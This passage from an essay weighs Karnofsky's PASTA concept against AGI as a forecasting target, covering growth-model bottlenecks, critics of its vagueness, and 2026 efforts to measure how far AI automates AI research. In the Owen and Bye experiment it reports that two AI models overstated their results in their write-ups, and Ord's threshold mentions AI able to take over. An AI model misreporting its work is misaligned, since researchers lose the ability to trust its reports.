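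Weak links also don't rule out a period of explosive growth. Under Jones and Tonetti's main assumptions, infinite productivity at 95% of tasks would raise output about twentyfold. That would add about 4% a year if spread over 75 years, or 35% a year if spread over ten. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) similarly argues that bottlenecks still permit huge temporary gains. It estimates that if AI automates nearly everything, the chance of explosive growth this century is about 50%. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not overturn their result as long as automation advances quickly enough. The disagreement is therefore largely about how fast automation will spread, which neither side can settle with a growth model.

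### Research or everything else

Erdil and Barnett agree that AI could bring much faster growth, perhaps ten times today's rate or more, but they don't think research will be the main cause. US labor productivity grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022, and they attribute only about 0.4 percentage points of this, or 20%, to research and development. About half came from giving workers more and better equipment, and much of the rest from better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge. The US also spends about 20 times as much on all labor as on research labor. They conclude that automating ordinary work would be worth more than automating research, and they expect it to happen first because research takes a wide range of abilities.

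Critics have replied that companies may automate AI research early. AI researchers are expensive, few regulations protect their jobs, and one brilliant idea can make up for many failed experiments. AI companies also know this work better than any other and have detailed records of it. Another reply is that money is a poor measure of what matters. A cure for cancer could be worth far more to people than it adds to output, and a country that automated only weapons and chip research could gain a lot of power without getting much richer.

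Past growth is also an imperfect guide. The 20% figure reflects the research people did when the number of researchers could grow only slowly, so it does not show what would happen if research effort suddenly became 1,000 times larger. Erdil and Barnett partly allow for this, accepting that a technology that automated all research and nothing else would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth.

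That would be remarkable, though well short of 30%. It fits the model above, in which automating research alone speeds up growth, but explosive growth requires automating production too. If Erdil and Barnett are right about the order of events, the world will have changed dramatically before PASTA arrives. Karnofsky could still be right about the importance of this century, but PASTA would be a poor event to forecast.

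### What partial automation has done so far

Experience so far is consistent with research being held back by its slowest steps. Erdil and Barnett point out that people have already automated significant parts of research, with labor-saving laboratory equipment, specialized software libraries and, more recently, AI that helps to write code. Science did not speed up dramatically as a result, and they call the benefits "rather marginal". In the wider economy, Davidson saw no sign in 2021 that growth was speeding up, and thought it might even be slowing down.

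Both observations predate the AI proofs of 2026. They are evidence against the view that partial automation will cause explosive growth, but they cannot refute a claim about full automation. If AI does half the work, ideas should pile up waiting for people to do the other half, and Karnofsky said that the loop would not close while innovation depended on humans. New discoveries also take years to affect productivity. Slow progress would be much stronger evidence against him if AI could already design and run the tests too, because the delay would then come from the experiments themselves rather than a shortage of people to do them.

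## Whether PASTA is less vague than AGI

PASTA can replace AGI in a forecast only if people can tell when it has arrived. In *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?*, Karnofsky estimated that the world had more than a 10% chance of seeing something "PASTA-like enough to qualify as 'transformative AI'" by 2036, about a 50% chance by 2060 and about a two-thirds chance by 2100. The philosopher Magnus Vinding's long comment on that post is still the fullest criticism of PASTA's definition.

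Vinding's main complaint was that the definition doesn't specify how much faster science has to become. AI might speed it up slightly or by orders of magnitude, and Karnofsky sometimes seemed to assume the larger figure. Vinding also thought that even complete automation need not bring a sudden change, because people could reach it gradually. Machines already do most of the calculations, illustrations and simulations in science, so a scientist from the past might say that people had automated the vast majority of the work, yet growth did not explode. Going from 90% to 99% automation could likewise take years and leave growth at a familiar rate.

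How familiar the step would be depends on how long it takes. If the work left to people sets the pace, going from 90% to 99% automation cuts that work tenfold and so makes research effort ten times larger. In the growth equation from the previous section, again with λ = 1 and φ = −2, technology that had been improving by 1% a year would be improving by about 3% a year at the end of a 20-year step, or about 8% at the end of a two-year step. Vinding was right that the same automation can be gradual or abrupt, though on these numbers even the gradual version would triple the pace of progress.

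Karnofsky replied that he believed some degree of automation would bring dramatically faster scientific progress than people have ever seen. He did not think this was self-evident or "tightly proven" by the series, but he thought he had given the main reasons for it, including the feedback loop and the enormous potential of particular technologies. He admitted that "transformative AI" was too vague to give to superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. But he knew of no better way to point to something important, and thought most readers could get a pretty good idea of what he meant.

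Vinding disagreed. He asked why a term unfit for forecasts that people can later check should be used to forecast a single number, the year of arrival. He pointed out that the world economy almost tripled during the Industrial Revolution, which lasted 80 years by some datings, and grew about thirtyfold in the 80 years to 2020. One could therefore already argue that existing software has helped cause a comparable transition.

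This is a serious problem for "transformative AI" but a smaller one for PASTA, since nobody could claim that the software of 2021 was able to do all the work of research. A probability for a vague event can also be useful if the disputed period is short. Between 2036 and 2060, Karnofsky's probability rises by about 1.7 percentage points a year. If people later disagreed by five years about when PASTA arrived, his figures would shift by about eight points, which is small compared with his own uncertainty. If they disagreed by decades, the figures would mean very little.

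### Tasks or speed

The question about the size of the speed-up leads to a dilemma, because Karnofsky's definition mentions both a body of work and an effect.

If PASTA means AI that can do a certain range of tasks, forecasters can look for it without waiting for growth statistics, but the definition implies nothing about growth. Karnofsky has to argue separately that AI with these abilities would cause explosive change, and that argument depends on disputed estimates of how quickly ideas get harder to find and how much slow experiments delay everything else.

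Now suppose PASTA means AI that makes science, say, ten times faster. The claim that PASTA would bring dramatic change is then true by definition rather than a finding about AI, and PASTA's arrival becomes harder to forecast. Evidence that AI can write papers and design experiments no longer shows that PASTA is near, unless someone also shows that these abilities would make science ten times faster.

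Karnofsky's reply to Vinding fits the task definition, since he treated the speed-up as something he believed and had to defend. His dates are harder to interpret. Something "PASTA-like enough" to be transformative must have the abilities and be powerful enough to change the world, so a single probability covers both conditions, and two would be clearer. For example, if someone saw a 50% chance that AI could do the tasks by 2060, and a 60% chance that dramatic acceleration would follow if it could, the chance of both would be 30%. A critic could then accept the first number and dispute the second, which is roughly Vinding's position.

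### Which human activities

The phrase "all of the human activities" also needs a date. It could refer to what scientists did in 2021 or to whatever they are doing when someone checks.

A list of research tasks fixed in 2021 would be easier for forecasters to use, but AI could finish the list and still leave people with enough new tasks to hold research back. Researchers take on new work as machines take over the old. In 2026, for example, mathematicians were checking that a statement in Lean was the one they had meant to prove, and OpenAI's staff were moving ideas between groups of agents.

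If the activities PASTA must automate are whatever research involves at the time, PASTA arrives only when no important part of research needs a person. Karnofsky's argument requires this reading, since the feedback loop closes only once the scarcity of human minds stops limiting innovation. But he wrote of AI doing everything that "formerly required a human", which sounds more like a fixed list.

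The choice of reading also affects Vinding's historical argument. Machines may well have taken over most of what scientists did in 1900, but people moved on to other work and science still depended on them. On the reading Karnofsky needs, science was never 90% automated, so the lack of an explosion is weak evidence about what would happen if it were. But on that reading, nobody can list the tasks in advance. A forecaster who estimates that AI does 60% of research in one year and 70% in another may be measuring shares of two different sets of tasks.

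### Precision and relevance

The Metaculus question about AGI has none of these problems. Besides passing the Turing test and assembling the model Ferrari, the system must average at least 90% on a large set of exam-style questions, score at least 75% in every subject, and solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on its first try. It must also be unified enough to explain its own reasoning.

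Anyone can check these criteria, but they may have little to do with AI's impact. Mo Putera, a reader of Karnofsky's series, preferred PASTA because Karnofsky had started from the outcome that matters, explosive growth, and worked back to what would cause it. That is a good reason to care about PASTA, but it doesn't make PASTA easier to recognize. Working backward is also how PASTA's effect came to be mixed up with the tasks it would perform.

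Zach Stein-Perlman, who has written about which AI milestones people should forecast, argued that a good milestone should track something people care about and be easy to forecast. Ideally it would also be simple or concrete, and depend only on what the AI can do. He thought "AGI" and "transformative AI" did badly by these criteria. In his hypothetical example, the AI of 2025 would take ten years to cause a transition like the Industrial Revolution if progress then stopped, while the AI of 2026 would take one. The AI of 2026 would bring about the transition, but the AI of 2025 was already capable of it, and the definition of transformative AI does not settle whether the AI of 2025 counts. A milestone such as AI doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers is more precise, but he expected it to come after the events that matter.

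He mentioned PASTA only in a list of alternatives. By his standards, it is fairly relevant and, when defined by tasks, depends mostly on what AI can do, but it isn't simple and it isn't easy to forecast. Another item on his list, the fraction of the cognitive tasks of 2020 that AI can do, avoids two of PASTA's ambiguities because it fixes the date and allows for degrees. He also quoted a suggestion that knowing when AI will reach various earlier levels, and how far apart they will be, may be more useful than knowing when transformative AI will arrive.

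Readers had a similar argument under Ord's *Broad Timelines* (2026), an essay on planning when nobody knows how soon advanced AI will come. Ord, like Toner, compared AGI to a cloud, and added that hikers can sensibly prepare to enter a cloud even though they won't be able to say exactly when they have entered it. His own threshold was AI capable of changing civilization, such as AI that could take over from humanity if it had the wrong aims, that had made half of all people permanently unemployable, or that had doubled the global rate of technological progress.

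One reader objected that these examples differ a lot and that each is vague, so people would argue for years over whether AI could take over, just as they had argued about AGI. Ord agreed, but knew of no crisp definition that would tell him how much time people had left to prepare. He could instead ask when AI will be able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs, but he would need another forecast of how that year relates to the deadline. The answer might also depend on a last 1% of jobs that people reserve for humans for legal or personal reasons, which has little to do with the danger.

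Ord's reply is convincing about remote work. It helps PASTA less, because in research the last 1% may keep everything slow, as Amdahl's law implies.

### Measuring the automation of AI research

Vagueness would matter less if people could measure progress toward PASTA. The best place to try is AI research and development, because automating it would most directly speed up progress toward PASTA. By 2026, several groups had tried to measure how much of this work AI could do.

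Epoch AI's *Toward an O∗NET for AI R&D* (2026) is the most literal attempt to list the tasks PASTA would have to do. It is named after O∗NET, a database that economists use to divide American jobs into tasks. O∗NET itself is too coarse for this purpose. Its first task for computer researchers is to analyze problems and develop solutions involving hardware and software, which covers almost everything they do. Epoch AI's list has over sixty tasks in six categories, some as specific as watching a training run and catching problems as they emerge. The staff rated each task from 0 to 5. At 0 AI adds nothing, at 3 it does large chunks of the task under close human direction, and at 5 it does the whole task with little or no human involvement. If the list were complete, AI that scored 5 on every task would be PASTA for this one field.

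Epoch AI acknowledged the difficulties. The ratings are subjective, new tasks may appear, and others may become unnecessary. For example, AIs that can share information in other ways may never need to write a memo summarizing key takeaways. They might also make progress in ways that look nothing like human research, and the list would then omit the work that mattered. A count of automated tasks would not show how much time the remaining ones take.

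Companies can count how much their researchers use AI more easily than they can rate tasks. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, OpenAI's research organization logs 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labor. This figure measures effort, so a day an agent spends on a hopeless idea counts as much as a day it spends making a discovery.

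Two experiments tested results instead. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of whether AI can invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published and the AI had never seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. After experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both models overstated their results when they wrote them up. Two newer models came closer to matching the human method, but they already knew about it. This problem will recur, since each new model may have read about the discovery it is supposed to make. The test also covers only one invention, and many human researchers might have failed to match it too.

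In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues reported a broader test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents two research questions that people had worked on but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two projects are too few to show how often agents would fail, and the verdicts rest on those authors' judgment. Still, the result is a reason for caution about tests with an automatic score, on which agents have sometimes beaten human experts. A researcher also has to decide what evidence would settle a question and notice when an approach has failed.

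*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the figures behind this conclusion. Scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks were rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times the old rate.

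The estimate is less secure than the interval suggests. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggested that this last figure is lower because Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or because its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Outsiders therefore cannot check the conclusion, and METR reported that much of the hidden evidence was open to several interpretations.

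These findings show that the choice between tasks and speed matters in practice. In the tests of whole research projects, AI was nowhere near replacing researchers, yet METR estimated that it had already helped to double the pace of progress. Part of the gap may come from differences between the models, but both findings can be true, because people who no longer have to write code or monitor experiments can get much more done. In 2026, a forecaster would have recorded far more change by tracking speed than by waiting for AI to do all the tasks. METR (2026) had raised a related objection in May, that Anthropic's earlier risk report missed the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

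Anthropic's safety policy now has a threshold based on the speed of AI progress. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold is met if the company observes or expects progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if it is plausible that the cause is the automation of research rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs. Karnofsky has a professional stake in this policy. He has worked at Anthropic since 2025, and his job focuses on the policy's design, according to the notes to Clearer Thinking's podcast interview *The most important century* (2025).

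The threshold looks much easier to apply than the definition of PASTA, but people still disagreed about when Anthropic reached it. In early November 2026 the company stated in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thought the evidence showed that it already had. On November 10 Anthropic declared the threshold met, "based on what we expect from future models" rather than on what it had observed from current ones. The policy allows this, so the declaration does not settle whether progress had doubled. Even an observed doubling would not have been PASTA, since it would concern one field in which people still did essential work. But the disagreement over whether Anthropic had already met the threshold or was about to is far smaller than the disagreement among forecasts of AGI, which differ by decades.
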